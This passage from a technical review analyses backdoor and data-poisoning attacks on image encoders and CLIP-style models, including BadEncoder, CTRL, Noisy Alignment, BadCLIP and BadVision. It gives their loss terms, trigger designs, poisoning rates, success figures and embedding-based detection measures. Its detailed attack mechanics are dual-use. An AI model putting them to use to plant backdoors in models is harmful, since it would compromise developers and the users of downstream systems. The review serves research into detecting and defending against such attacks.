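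In another test, they put the patch on 5% of the training pictures, chosen at random from all classes. Accuracy on trigger images was only about 5 points lower than with a clean encoder, even though there were ten times as many poisoned pictures. The patch did far more damage when it appeared with only one class, as the cross-covariance argument would suggest.

The attack had little effect on three methods that don't match two views of a picture. Average counts were 58 for Jigsaw, which learns to reassemble shuffled pieces; 63 for RotNet, which predicts rotations; and 82 for MAE, which fills in hidden parts. Saha and colleagues suspect that matching views creates the vulnerability. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Jigsaw and RotNet classifiers were just 20% accurate, and for MAE the researchers retrained the whole network on clean labelled pictures.

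They also tested whether the attack depends on pairs in which only one view contains the trigger. They changed MoCo v2 so that one view always came from the poisoned picture and the other from its clean original. The count fell from 461 to 52. This seems to contradict the argument that such pairs create the link.

### Where CTRL's 99% comes from

Li and colleagues gave CTRL a faint trigger spread across the whole picture, so that it would survive augmentation better than a patch. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack had these success rates:

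| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

Clean encoders assigned about 10% to 12% of trigger images to the target on CIFAR-10 and less than 2% on the other datasets. Poisoning changed clean accuracy by less than 2 points.

In their abstract, Li and colleagues claim a success rate of at least 99% with no more than 1% of the data poisoned, and in the introduction they give CIFAR-10 as the dataset. The main results are all far lower. The 99% figure comes from a separate test with SimCLR, in which they kept the training trigger unchanged and made the test trigger stronger. Success was 36% when the two triggers were equally strong and 99% when the test trigger was five times as strong. In the main results, the test trigger is twice as strong as the training trigger.

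An attacker can choose a stronger trigger at test time, so the 99% result describes a possible attack, but it comes from the easiest of the three datasets and one training method. It should also be compared with a clean encoder tested at the same trigger strength, because a strong enough pattern can disturb a clean encoder too. The paper doesn't state what trigger strength its clean baselines used. The 36% result is also uncertain, because another test at the same nominal strength gave 67.3%.

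The attack's success rate also depended on the network and the poisoning rate. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 38.3% to 85.3% across four types of network, which hardly supports Li and colleagues' description of the attack as insensitive to the encoder. Lowering the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.5% reduced the success rate to nearly 50%, and at 0.1% it was 61 percentage points lower than at 1%.

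Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on different datasets from those used to train the encoders. With an encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-100, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified 55.7% of clean pictures and 20.5% of trigger images. When the classifier's dataset lacked the target class, the classifier tended to put trigger images in similar classes, such as "bus" and "pickup truck" when the target was "truck". As with the dog breeds, the trigger moved pictures to a region of the embedding space that held related things, and the classifier gave them the labels it had for that region.

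### Pairing the trigger with unrelated pictures

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* that earlier image-only attacks are fragile because they place the trigger and the target object in the same picture and rely on training to connect them. The poisoned data doesn't teach the encoder to ignore the rest of a trigger image, so the embedding of a panda with the trigger may still be close to that of an ordinary panda.

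They start from what an attacker with control of training would optimise, which is the cosine between a trigger image and a picture of the target class. Let u be the target picture's embedding, with length 1, and v the trigger image's embedding. Split v into a part along u, of length α, and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it. Then

cos(v, u) = α / √(α² + ‖v⊥‖²)

If α is 0.4 and the remainder has length 0.8, the cosine is 0.45. Halving the remainder raises the cosine to 0.71. Chen and colleagues call increasing α "alignment" and shrinking the remainder "noise compression", and they argue that earlier poisoning attacks lacked noise compression.

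However, the formula doesn't establish two separate mechanisms. Doubling α also raises the cosine to 0.71, because only the ratio of α to the remainder matters. Once v has length 1, the squares of the two parts add up to 1, so one can't grow unless the other shrinks. The case for the new attack therefore depends on its results.

Noisy Alignment combines two pictures in each poisoned example: one of the target class, and one of something else that contains the trigger. Two random views of the example then often show one picture each, and the loss pulls their embeddings together as a positive pair. This table compares success rates on ImageNet-100, where each of the first four attacks poisoned about 0.5% of the pictures. In the last row, the attacker controls training and can choose the positive pairs directly.

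| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| Patch on the target's own pictures | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Optimised trigger of Sun and colleagues | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Attacker chooses the pairs | 97.3% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |

Noisy Alignment did best among the poisoning attacks with three of the four methods. With BYOL, the optimised trigger scored higher, but Chen and colleagues found that it also moves pictures towards the target in clean encoders. Correcting for this lowered its success rate from 77.6% to 47.1%. On CIFAR-10, the same correction lowered success rates from about 99% to between 9% and 18%, so most of that apparent success comes from a weakness in ordinary encoders rather than a backdoor.

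CTRL failed here largely because the training included blur, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues removed blur on CIFAR-10, CTRL's success rate rose from between 11% and 22% to between 40% and 81%. Noisy Alignment reached 73% to 86% on CIFAR-10 with blur. However, the paper lists about 2,500 poisoned pictures for CIFAR-10 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but 2,500 of 50,000 training pictures is 5%. One of those numbers must be wrong, so the CIFAR-10 results are hard to compare with others.

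The last row of the table helps explain Saha and colleagues' puzzling test. In both experiments, only one view carried the trigger. Saha and colleagues took both views from the same picture, so the encoder could match them by the object and ignore the trigger. When Chen and colleagues put the trigger on a picture of something else, it was the only consistent clue to the other view, and success exceeded 96%. A trigger in only one view can therefore create a strong link if the object in that view doesn't already explain the match.

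Two further results fit this account. When a network was trained with labels and the patch appeared on pictures of the target class, the attack succeeded only 24.8% of the time on ImageNet-100, perhaps because the object was already enough to predict the label. When Chen and colleagues required every crop to keep at least 80% of the picture, which made it hard for the two views to show separate pictures, the success rate of Noisy Alignment fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. The larger crops also lowered clean accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9%, so the encoder had changed in other ways too.

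### Newer image-text experiments and larger encoders

Chen and colleagues adapted their attack to CLIP by placing the trigger on unrelated pictures and giving them captions about the target. They trained a model on 50,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, of which 250 were poisoned (0.5%, though the paper says 0.05%). The attack succeeded on every trigger image, compared with 87.1% when the poisoned pairs used pictures of the target class. This supports the idea that image-text poisoning works best when only the trigger connects the picture to its caption.

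The experiments also included ViT-Base, a transformer that many published CLIP and SigLIP models use as their image encoder. Fine-tuning existing models on poisoned data gave attack success rates of 100% for CLIP and 99.0% for SigLIP. A ViT-Base model trained from scratch reached 93.1%, but its clean accuracy was only 16.2%, so it was a poor stand-in for the encoders people use. The fine-tuned models were much better, but fine-tuning gives a small poisoned dataset more influence than it would have in the original training.

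*ToxicTextCLIP* reports attacks on models trained from scratch on a million pairs. In its targeted attack, 35 poisoned captions for each of 24 photographs made the model misclassify 95.8% of the photographs as intended, compared with 62.5% for an earlier method. For a backdoor in the text, 100 poisoned pairs linked a rare word to pictures of boats. When a search contained that word, the target images ranked first 92.7% of the time on Conceptual Captions and 70.6% on YFCC, compared with 0.4% for clean models. This trigger moves a text embedding, so the result doesn't show how easily a mark on an image would move the image's embedding.

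The image encoder in these tests was again a ResNet-50, and the training set was a third the size of Carlini and Terzis's smaller dataset. Newer attacks are more effective, but neither of these studies trained an encoder from scratch on more data than Carlini and Terzis did in 2021. The two studies' evidence on larger encoders comes mainly from fine-tuning.

### Why image-text training seems to need less poison

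| Backdoor | Training examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CLIP | 3 million pairs | 300 | 0.01% | about 50% |
| Trigger word, CLIP | 1 million pairs | 100 | 0.01% | 92.7% |
| Noisy Alignment, CLIP | 50,000 pairs | 250 | 0.5% | 100% |
| Noisy Alignment, MoCo v2 | about 130,000 images | 650 | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Patch, MoCo v2 | about 130,000 images | 650 | 0.5% | 9% |
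| CTRL, SimCLR on ImageNet-100 | 130,000 images | 1,300 | 1% | 20.4% |
| CTRL, SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 500 | 1% | 85.3% |

The patch attack on CLIP needed a poisoning rate 50 to 100 times lower than the image-only attacks did, but the number of poisoned examples differed only about twofold to fourfold. Carlini and Terzis found much the same effect from 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 50,000, a rate of 0.6%, so most of the gap in rates could come from dataset size. Nobody has shown that image-only attacks keep working with a fixed number of poisoned examples as the dataset grows, as a fair comparison would require.

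Image-text poisoning should still be easier, because the attacker writes the caption and can name the target directly, while an image-only attacker depends on random crops to produce a useful pair. An image-text attacker can also put the trigger on pictures that don't show the target. Noisy Alignment partly recreates this situation without captions, and its higher success fits this explanation.

Cropping probably contributes as well. In Li and colleagues' experiments with image-only training, a patch fixed in one corner did no better than chance, while a patch in random positions reached 33% to 53% success on CIFAR-10. They attribute the failure to crops that often remove the corner. But a patch fixed in one corner worked well in Carlini and Terzis's experiments. CLIP matches a picture with its caption, so the trigger has to survive cropping in only one view instead of two.

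Experiments with similar poisoning rates can also differ in how much of the target class they poison. When 1% of the training set is poisoned, CTRL's poisoned pictures equal a tenth of the target class on CIFAR-10 and all of it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Saha and colleagues poisoned half of the target class at a rate of 0.5%. Even these small rates require a powerful attacker, because someone who can alter a few hundred web pages could not mark half of all the dog photographs on the internet.

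Even the same attack gives different results in different laboratories, so a difference between two papers can reflect the laboratories more than the attacks. With BYOL on ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues' patch attack succeeded about 29% of the time in their own tests. Li and colleagues measured 7.6% at twice the poisoning rate, using images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Chen and colleagues measured 70.2% at the original rate, after longer training and with rescaled embeddings. Results also depend on when success is measured. Chen and colleagues saw one earlier attack reach 60% to 80% early in training and then often decline.

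### What the trials establish about cause

These experiments are strong evidence that poisoned examples can cause a backdoor. The researchers chose which examples to add, and they also trained clean encoders and tested them with the same trigger. The attacks generally succeeded more often with more poison, and much less often when Saha and colleagues spread the patch across all classes. A weakness already present in clean encoders can't explain that pattern, although it did explain much of the optimised trigger's success on CIFAR-10.

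The evidence is weaker on how the change happens inside the encoder. Success rates measure which labels the model predicts, and the similarity measure that Carlini and Terzis used shows that embeddings cluster but not where. The tests with altered views come closer to isolating a mechanism, but they changed several things at once.

The largest uncertainty is how many poisoned examples an attacker would need at larger scales. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiments stopped at 3 million pairs and models of about 30 million parameters, while OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs. For a dataset of that size, about 300 poisoned examples might be enough if success depends on their number, but the attacker would need about 40,000 if it depends on their share of the data. The plateau between 50,000 and 3 million pairs supports the lower estimate, but the decline with 75 poisoned pairs and the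 weaker targeted attack on YFCC suggest that a fixed number eventually stops being enough.

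## Experiments in which the attacker trains or edits the encoder

An attacker who supplies the encoder can train it with a loss that directly links the trigger to the target. BadEncoder (Jia et al., 2021) does this with three cosine similarities. Later attacks keep the general idea but change the trigger, the target or the part of the model that the attacker trains.

### The three terms of BadEncoder

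The attacker starts with a clean encoder f and trains a copy of it, f′. This takes a collection of unlabelled images and at least one reference image r, which is a picture of the target class, such as a truck. Write x for an ordinary image and x* for the same image with the trigger. With one reference image, the loss has three terms:

L₀ = −average over x of cos(f′(x*), f′(r))

L₁ = −cos(f′(r), f(r))

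L₂ = −average over x of cos(f′(x), f(x))

Training minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂. Jia and colleagues set both weights to 1 by default, so the lowest possible total is −3.

L₀, the trigger term, raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of trigger images and that of the reference image. L₁, the reference term, keeps the reference image's embedding where the clean encoder put it. L₂, the clean-image term, does the same for ordinary images, so that classifiers built on the encoder stay accurate. Because f′ starts as a copy of f, the clean-image term starts at its minimum of −1, where its gradient is zero. It takes effect only when changes that move the embeddings of trigger images also move those of ordinary images.

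The loss contains no labels, captions or negative pairs, so the attack doesn't depend on how the clean encoder was originally trained.

### How a later classifier inherits the backdoor

Suppose a user downloads f′, freezes it and trains a classifier on clean, correctly labelled pictures. The truck pictures map to one region of the embedding space, and the classifier learns to label that region "truck". If the reference image also maps to that region, so do the trigger images, because their embeddings are close to it. The classifier receives only the embedding, so it labels the trigger images "truck" too. The user's data contain no trigger images, so training does not correct this error.

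A linear classifier shows how close two embeddings must be to guarantee the same label. Suppose it works on embeddings of length 1 and its boundaries pass through the origin. If the reference image's embedding lies 30 degrees from the nearest boundary, any trigger image whose embedding is within 30 degrees of the reference (a cosine above 0.87) must get the same label. Images further away may also get that label, but this isn't guaranteed. Jia and colleagues used a classifier with two hidden layers on unscaled embeddings, so this bound doesn't apply exactly to their experiments.

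### Success rates and clean accuracy

Jia and colleagues trained their own encoders with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 or STL-10 and planted backdoors in them. They also modified two published encoders, one that Google trained on ImageNet and the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP. The trigger was a white square covering about a tenth of the small images and a twentieth of the larger ones. The baseline is the success rate of the same trigger with a clean encoder.

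| Encoder | Task | Baseline | Attack success | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | STL-10 photographs | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% | 76.18% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 2.79% | 98.64% | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 37.53% | 99.14% | 58.50% | 69.32% |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | STL-10 photographs | 10.24% | 99.99% | 95.66% | 95.68% |
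| CLIP, trained classifier | STL-10 photographs | 10.00% | 99.81% | 97.09% | 96.69% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL-10 photographs | 10.08% | 99.96% | 94.60% | 92.80% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 1.96% | 99.82% | 29.83% | 29.84% |

Accuracy on clean images usually changed by less than a point. The main exception was house numbers, where accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points with the SimCLR encoders. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training gave the encoder better features for these cluttered pictures. If so, the clean-image term did not preserve the embeddings of every kind of clean image. It covers only the attacker's own images, which here came from CIFAR-10 or STL-10 and included no house numbers.

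The collection did not have to resemble the encoder's original training data closely. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded on 99.55% of STL-10 trigger images, and with 10,000 photographs of food it succeeded on 98.15%. The difference was larger for house numbers, where success fell from 98.30% to 84.80%. Jia and colleagues also planted three triggers in one encoder, each for a different STL-10 class, and each worked at least 99.7% of the time.

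The BadEncoder paper also adapts an older method, Latent Backdoor Attack, which plants the backdoor in a classifier built on the encoder and relies on later fine-tuning to carry it over. Even when given half of the STL-10 test pictures from the non-target classes, this method reached an attack success rate of only 12.77%, compared with 99.59% for BadEncoder. Training directly on the embeddings evidently made a large difference.

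### What happens without each term

Jia and colleagues repeated the STL-10 attack with one term removed at a time:

| Term removed | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73% | 76.18% |
| Trigger term | 9.48% | 76.48% |
| Reference term | 59.15% | 75.85% |
| Clean-image term | 9.09% | 50.08% |

Removing the trigger term leaves nothing that ties the trigger to the target, so success drops to about the 10.38% baseline.

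Without the reference term, training can also lower the loss by moving the reference image's embedding towards those of the trigger images. The embeddings may then meet away from those of real trucks. Attack success was still well above the baseline, perhaps because the clean-image term keeps the embeddings of similar pictures in place, which partly holds the reference image's embedding too.

It is less obvious why the attack fails without the clean-image term, which exists to protect accuracy. With only the other two terms, an encoder could minimise the loss by giving every image the reference image's embedding. Training did not go that far, since the classifier was still right about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But Jia and colleagues found that, with the damaged encoder, the classifier misclassified the reference image itself, so trigger images may have had embeddings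 very close to the reference image's and still not received the attacker's target label.

### One reference image worked and two others failed

The attacker can't see the user's classifier, so choosing a picture of a truck doesn't guarantee that trigger images will be labelled "truck". Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks from the internet, keeping everything else the same. The attack succeeded 99.73% of the time with one picture, 11.64% with another and 0.23% with the third. The classifier recognised the successful picture as a truck and misclassified the other two.

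The 0.23% result is far below the clean baseline of 10.38%. If the trigger had done nothing, about a tenth of the images would still have been labelled "truck". The trigger probably moved nearly all of them towards the reference image, which lay in another class's region. The embeddings can therefore shift a lot even when the attack success rate is near zero.

The 99% results also depend on a favourable choice of reference image. For their main tests, Jia and colleagues assumed one that the later classifier classifies correctly.

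Using all three trucks together gave 99.24%, and Jia and colleagues conclude that one correctly classified reference image is enough. The loss doesn't guarantee this. If the three reference embeddings u₁, u₂ and u₃ have length 1 and stay fixed, the trigger embedding v with the highest average cosine points along their sum, because

cos(v, u₁) + cos(v, u₂) + cos(v, u₃) = v · (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)

when v also has length 1. That direction was evidently inside the truck region here, but two misclassified images could pull it outside in another case.

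### CLIP's text encoder and the measured cosines

Jia and colleagues changed only CLIP's image encoder, training it to embed images containing the trigger close to a reference photograph, yet zero-shot classification of those images failed almost completely. If a trigger image has exactly the same embedding as the photograph, it has the same cosine with every caption, so zero-shot classification gives both the same class. A classifier trained on the embeddings does too. This may be why both kinds of classifier failed in this attack, while some of Carlini and Terzis's poisoned models failed only in zero-shot classification.

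The attack's 100% success in zero-shot classification of house numbers is weak evidence of the backdoor's strength, because CLIP was already poor at recognizing digits. Its accuracy before the attack was 11.73%, about the same as guessing, and the clean model already put 53.55% of trigger images in the target class.

To measure the shift, Jia and colleagues computed the cosine between the reference image and each trigger image, using both the clean and the backdoored encoder. The backdoored encoder's scores were much higher. These scores are more direct evidence of the shift than the success rates, although the researchers published them as distribution curves without averages. Later researchers reported averages when they applied BadEncoder to larger models.

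### GhostEncoder's input-specific triggers

*GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) keeps BadEncoder's three loss terms but replaces its trigger, which is the same mark on every image, with a faint pattern that differs from image to image. A separate network produces the pattern by hiding the same short message in every image, so the encoder has to learn what these patterns have in common.

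The attack did well on one task with the CIFAR-10 encoder and poorly on the others:

| Task | Baseline | Attack success | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 photographs | 8.61% | 96.57% | 76.14% | 76.28% |
| Traffic signs | 4.83% | 65.19% | 81.84% | 64.92% |
| House numbers | 20.98% | 24.41% | 61.72% | 55.98% |

The backdoor added only about 3 points to the baseline on house numbers. On traffic signs, it lowered clean accuracy by 17 points, which contradicts the paper's general claim that the attack preserves the encoder's usefulness. Wang and colleagues used a weaker trigger for these two tasks than for STL-10, so the results can't show whether varied triggers are harder to learn in general.

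Their tests are also a reason for caution about BadEncoder's numbers. With an encoder trained on STL-10, they measured 23.37% success for BadEncoder on house numbers, below the 34.48% baseline. Jia and colleagues had reported 97.64% for the same combination. Wang and colleagues don't investigate the gap, but a different reference image could explain it, given how much the choice of truck mattered.

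### Moving the text towards the image

Two groups named their attacks BadCLIP. In *BadCLIP* by Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), the attacker leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on network. The attack exploits prompt learning, a way of adapting CLIP to a task with few labelled images. Prompt learning replaces the fixed opening of a hand-written description, such as "a photo of a" in "a photo of a dog", with numerical vectors that are adjusted during training. In some versions of prompt learning, a small network computes these vectors separately for each image, so the text embedding for "dog" depends on the image being classified.

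Bai and colleagues train that network and the trigger together. Let p(c | x) be the probability that the adapted model gives class c for image x, calculated from cosines as in ordinary zero-shot classification. With t as the target class and y as the correct class, the loss is

L = average of −log p(t | x*) + average of −log p(y | x)

One part of the loss raises the probability of the target class for trigger images, and the other keeps clean images correctly classified. The loss doesn't determine whether the image embedding moves toward the text embedding or the reverse.

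In practice, both contributed. Bai and colleagues compared images with target-class descriptions in four combinations, with and without the trigger on each side. The average cosine was highest when the trigger influenced both the image and text embeddings. In a two-dimensional plot of the image embeddings, trigger images were still separated by their original class, whereas BadEncoder's loss requires them to gather at one point.

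With 16 labelled images per class, the attack succeeded on average 99.52% of the time across 11 datasets, and 99.02% of the time on classes absent from the attacker's training images. When Bai and colleagues used fixed learned prompts, which the trigger can't change, the success rate was 95.31% on the training classes but only 2.21% on the others. The attack therefore needed prompts that the trigger could change in order to carry over to new classes.

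Clean accuracy on the classes used in training averaged 79.55%, compared with 80.47% for a similar method without a backdoor. Some losses were larger. On the unseen classes in a dataset of pet breeds, accuracy was 84.03% with the backdoor and 97.69% with the similar clean method.

This attack uses the original, clean CLIP image encoder. The trigger would have the same effect on image embeddings for anyone using that encoder, so that part of the shift is an ordinary adversarial weakness. The backdoor is in the add-on network, so inspecting the image encoder would not reveal it.

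Bai and colleagues also tested how much data BadEncoder needs to modify CLIP. It reached 99.96% with 50,000 additional STL-10 images, but only 17.39% with 1,000 and 11.45% with 5,000 pictures of house numbers. The food photographs had worked for Jia and colleagues on a much smaller encoder, so unrelated images are sometimes enough, but not reliably.

### Closeness to both the target's captions and its photographs

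The other *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) aims instead for a backdoor that survives if a user later fine-tunes the model on clean data. Before changing any weights, the attacker optimises the trigger on the clean model so that trigger images are close to captions that describe the target, such as "a bag of bananas", and to real photographs of bananas. The attacker then adds the trigger to some training images, gives them banana captions and fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders with its usual loss.

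Liang, Zhu and colleagues argue that if trigger images are already near the target's captions, training needs to change the weights only slightly to link them to the target. If the trigger images also resemble real target photographs in embedding space, later training on such photographs is less likely to undo that link. The researchers frame this argument using Bayes' rule, but it only motivates the design and doesn't prove that the backdoor will last.

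Because of the modality gap between captions and photographs, meeting one of these aims doesn't guarantee the other.

Liang, Zhu and colleagues report that, after defensive fine-tuning, their attack's success rate is 45.3 percentage points higher than that of the leading earlier attacks. *BadCLIP++* (2026) also aims for stealth and persistence.

The researchers assume an attacker who controls training, but they point out that the same poisoned pairs could go into a dataset for someone else to train on, since the method uses CLIP's own loss. The optimised trigger also makes it harder to tell why the attack succeeds. The researchers describe the ideal trigger as one that already misleads the unmodified model, so comparing the results with a clean encoder's is especially important for this kind of attack.

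### Encoders inside large vision-language models

Many systems that answer questions about pictures combine a ready-made image encoder with a language model. A connecting module converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, and MiniGPT-4 uses an EVA encoder. Developers often freeze the encoder, so a backdoor in it passes unchanged into the finished system.

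Attackers can also target parts other than the encoder. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, lists some that alter the connecting module and others that also retrain the language model. It lists BadVision as an attack on the vision encoder, which *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) also counts among the parts attackers modify. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* includes TrojViT, a more direct edit that plants a backdoor in a vision transformer by flipping individual bits of its stored weights.

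BadVision is the work of Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. A classifier needs only enough information to pick a class, but a system that describes pictures also uses details such as colour and background. The encoder therefore passes on a much larger output, sometimes more than 40,000 numbers. BadVision tries to make this whole output resemble that of one chosen target image. Its main term is

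−average over x of cos(f′(x*), f(r))

where r is now the target image. Because f is the clean encoder, f(r) can't move, so this one term does the work of BadEncoder's trigger and reference terms together. Another term keeps clean images in place, as in BadEncoder. A further term keeps the encoder's response to other disturbances close to that of the clean encoder, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. The attacker optimises a faint trigger on the clean encoder before training f′.

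Liu and Zhang counted an attack as successful when the system's caption named the main subject of the target image, such as a cat on a carpet. The table gives their results on COCO photographs. The adversarial attack adds one optimised noise pattern to every image and doesn't change the encoder.

| Encoder and attack | Average cosine with target image | Average cosine of clean images with their original embeddings | Attack success |
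|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no attack | 0.286 | | |
| CLIP, adversarial noise | 0.548 | | 21% |
| CLIP, BadEncoder | 0.588 | 0.550 | 2% |
| CLIP, BadVision | 0.850 | 0.952 | 100% |
| EVA, no attack | 0.506 | | |
| EVA, adversarial noise | 0.542 | | 3% |
| EVA, BadEncoder | 0.722 | 0.878 | 99% |
| EVA, BadVision | 0.759 | 0.881 | 99% |

BadEncoder doubled the average cosine similarity to the target in CLIP but almost never produced the intended caption. It also moved the embeddings of clean images far from their original values, and LLaVA then performed badly even without the trigger. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP lacked the capacity to learn this backdoor and keep its normal function. But Jia and colleagues had modified CLIP for classification with little loss of accuracy, so the difficulty may come from controlling a much larger output.

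Cosine similarity alone doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. On CLIP, adversarial noise had a lower cosine similarity than BadEncoder but produced the target caption more often. On EVA, where unrelated images already averaged 0.506, a similarity of 0.722 was enough for an attack to succeed.

On CLIP, noise alone raised the cosine 46% as much as BadVision did, compared with 14% on EVA. Changing the encoder therefore seems to account for about half of BadVision's shift on CLIP and most of it on EVA. This is only a rough estimate, because the noise pattern was not BadVision's own trigger.

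The attack succeeded on EVA, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images instead of comparing pairs. An attacker can therefore plant this kind of backdoor in an encoder trained without a contrastive loss.

The effects went beyond captions. With the trigger, LLaVA's scores on eight tests fell by an average of 77.6%, a measure Liu and Zhang call relative error. Its average score on clean images fell by 1.4 points. On two question-answering tests, LLaVA with the trigger answered only 54% of yes-or-no questions correctly, which is close to guessing. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the same encoder was used in a larger version of LLaVA, without further training by the attacker. A version of BadVision with no target, meant only to make the system fail, caused a 98.7% error.

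### Edited encoders and poisoned ones

BadEncoder and BadVision show that such encoders exist, but not that data poisoning alone produces them, because the attacker's loss includes comparisons that no ordinary developer would make. BadEncoder also exposes its encoder to the trigger far more often than Carlini and Terzis's poisoning did. Its standard setting uses 50,000 trigger images in each of 200 passes, or 10 million presentations, whereas Carlini and Terzis used 300 poisoned pairs over 30 passes, or 9,000 presentations.

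Liu and Zhang compared the outcomes directly. They applied two poisoning attacks to CLIP, one by Carlini and Terzis and one by Liang, Zhu and colleagues, and measured how close trigger images came to a chosen target image. With one CLIP encoder, the average cosine on COCO photographs rose from 0.120 to 0.126 and 0.127. With another, it rose from 0.232 to 0.265 and 0.244. BadVision raised the average by 0.564 on the larger CLIP encoder in LLaVA.

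The comparison is somewhat unfair to the poisoning attacks, which are designed to match a class or its captions rather than one particular photograph. Liu and Zhang accept that such attacks are good at producing the target label. Their measurements still show that an attacker can produce that label without giving trigger images nearly the same embedding as a chosen photograph.

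## Measuring and detecting backdoors in the embeddings

Several groups have measured where backdoors move embeddings, rather than inferring the shift from wrong labels. Some have used the patterns they found to detect backdoored encoders, poisoned training examples or trigger images.

### How tightly trigger images cluster

Carlini and Terzis measured the cosine similarity between pairs of ImageNet photographs in a CLIP model they had trained on 0.01% poisoned data. The average was about 0.1 for ordinary pairs and 0.78 when both photographs had the trigger. This difference matters for classification because the probability that two images share a label rose roughly exponentially with their cosine similarity.

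Their backdoor z-score expresses this difference as a number of standard deviations:

z = (mean cosine of trigger pairs − mean cosine of ordinary pairs) / (standard deviation for ordinary pairs)

The formula in their paper divides by the variance, but they evidently divided by the standard deviation. They place 0.78 five standard deviations above the ordinary value of 0.1, which implies a standard deviation of (0.78 − 0.1)/5 = 0.136. Dividing by the variance would give 0.78 a score of about 37, whereas their scores for successful backdoors are mostly between 5 and 6. Since no cosine can exceed 1, the highest possible score in this model is (1 − 0.1)/0.136, or about 6.6.

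Trigger images with an average cosine of 0.78 still have somewhat different embeddings. For a large set of vectors of length 1, the average cosine between pairs equals the squared length of their mean, so the typical distance of a vector from that mean is √(1 − average cosine). This distance is √(1 − 0.78) = 0.47 for trigger images and √(1 − 0.1) = 0.95 for ordinary ones, so the trigger roughly halved the spread.

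Encoders edited by an attacker can cluster trigger images much more tightly. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, measured the average cosine among 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures, using a clean encoder and one with a BadEncoder-style backdoor:

| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.219 | 0.292 |
| Backdoored encoder | 0.244 | 0.990 |

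Putting the same patch on every picture raised the clean encoder's average by only 0.07, so nearly all of the increase in the backdoored encoder came from the backdoor. An average of 0.990 corresponds to a typical distance from the mean of about 0.10, far below the 0.47 in the poisoned CLIP model. The two experiments used different networks and pictures, but the difference is consistent with the attack methods. BadEncoder trains the encoder to match every trigger image to the same reference image, while poisoned image-text pairs have varied captions.

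Neither measurement includes the target, so neither shows whether the cluster is anywhere near it.

### Overlap with the target class

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured where poisoned images lie relative to the target class. They compared networks trained on labels with encoders trained by SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Most of their attacks put the trigger on target-class images amounting to 1% of the training data. The main trigger was a faint pattern across the whole image, as in CTRL.

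Their entanglement ratio starts from clean pictures of the target class. For each of these pictures x, they found the k most similar embeddings in a pool with equal numbers of pictures from every class and the same number of poisoned pictures. The ratio for a class c is

ER(c) = average over x of (number of the k neighbours that belong to c) / k

Poisoned pictures count as a separate class, which makes 101 groups for CIFAR-100. If neighbours were random, each group would supply about 1% of them. With MoCo, poisoned pictures supplied about 31%, roughly as many as the target class. In the networks trained on labels, poisoned pictures were no more common among the neighbours than pictures from other classes.

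The paper reports using 800 pictures per class for the pool and 1,000 further target-class pictures as starting points, but CIFAR-100 has only 600 pictures per class. The ratio on that dataset must therefore come from smaller samples or repeated pictures.

If the poisoned pictures came from the training set, they already showed the target class, and even an encoder unaffected by the trigger would produce a high ratio. This explanation is less likely because when Li and colleagues varied the strength of the trigger, the ratio rose and then fell, much as the attack success rate did. If the pictures had shown the target class, the ratio should have been high even with a very weak trigger.

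The fall at high strengths also shows that a trigger can dominate an embedding without moving it to the target. On CIFAR-10, the attack on SimCLR succeeded 57.0% of the time with a 5 × 5 pixel patch, but 0.1% of the time with a 10 × 10 patch. Guessing would give about 10%, so the larger patch probably moved the images to a region the classifier associated with another class. Li and colleagues explain that poisoned images must keep some of the target object's features during training, because those features connect the trigger to the class.

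The link between the trigger and the target class forms gradually through the network. Li and colleagues truncated a backdoored SimCLR encoder at different depths and trained a classifier on the output. The attack succeeded 15.2% of the time at the shallowest cut they tested, 54.2% at a deeper one and 86.4% with the full encoder. Clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% over the same range. The early layers may respond to the trigger without linking it to the target, so a measurement taken there could miss most of the effect.

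### A tight cluster inside a looser class

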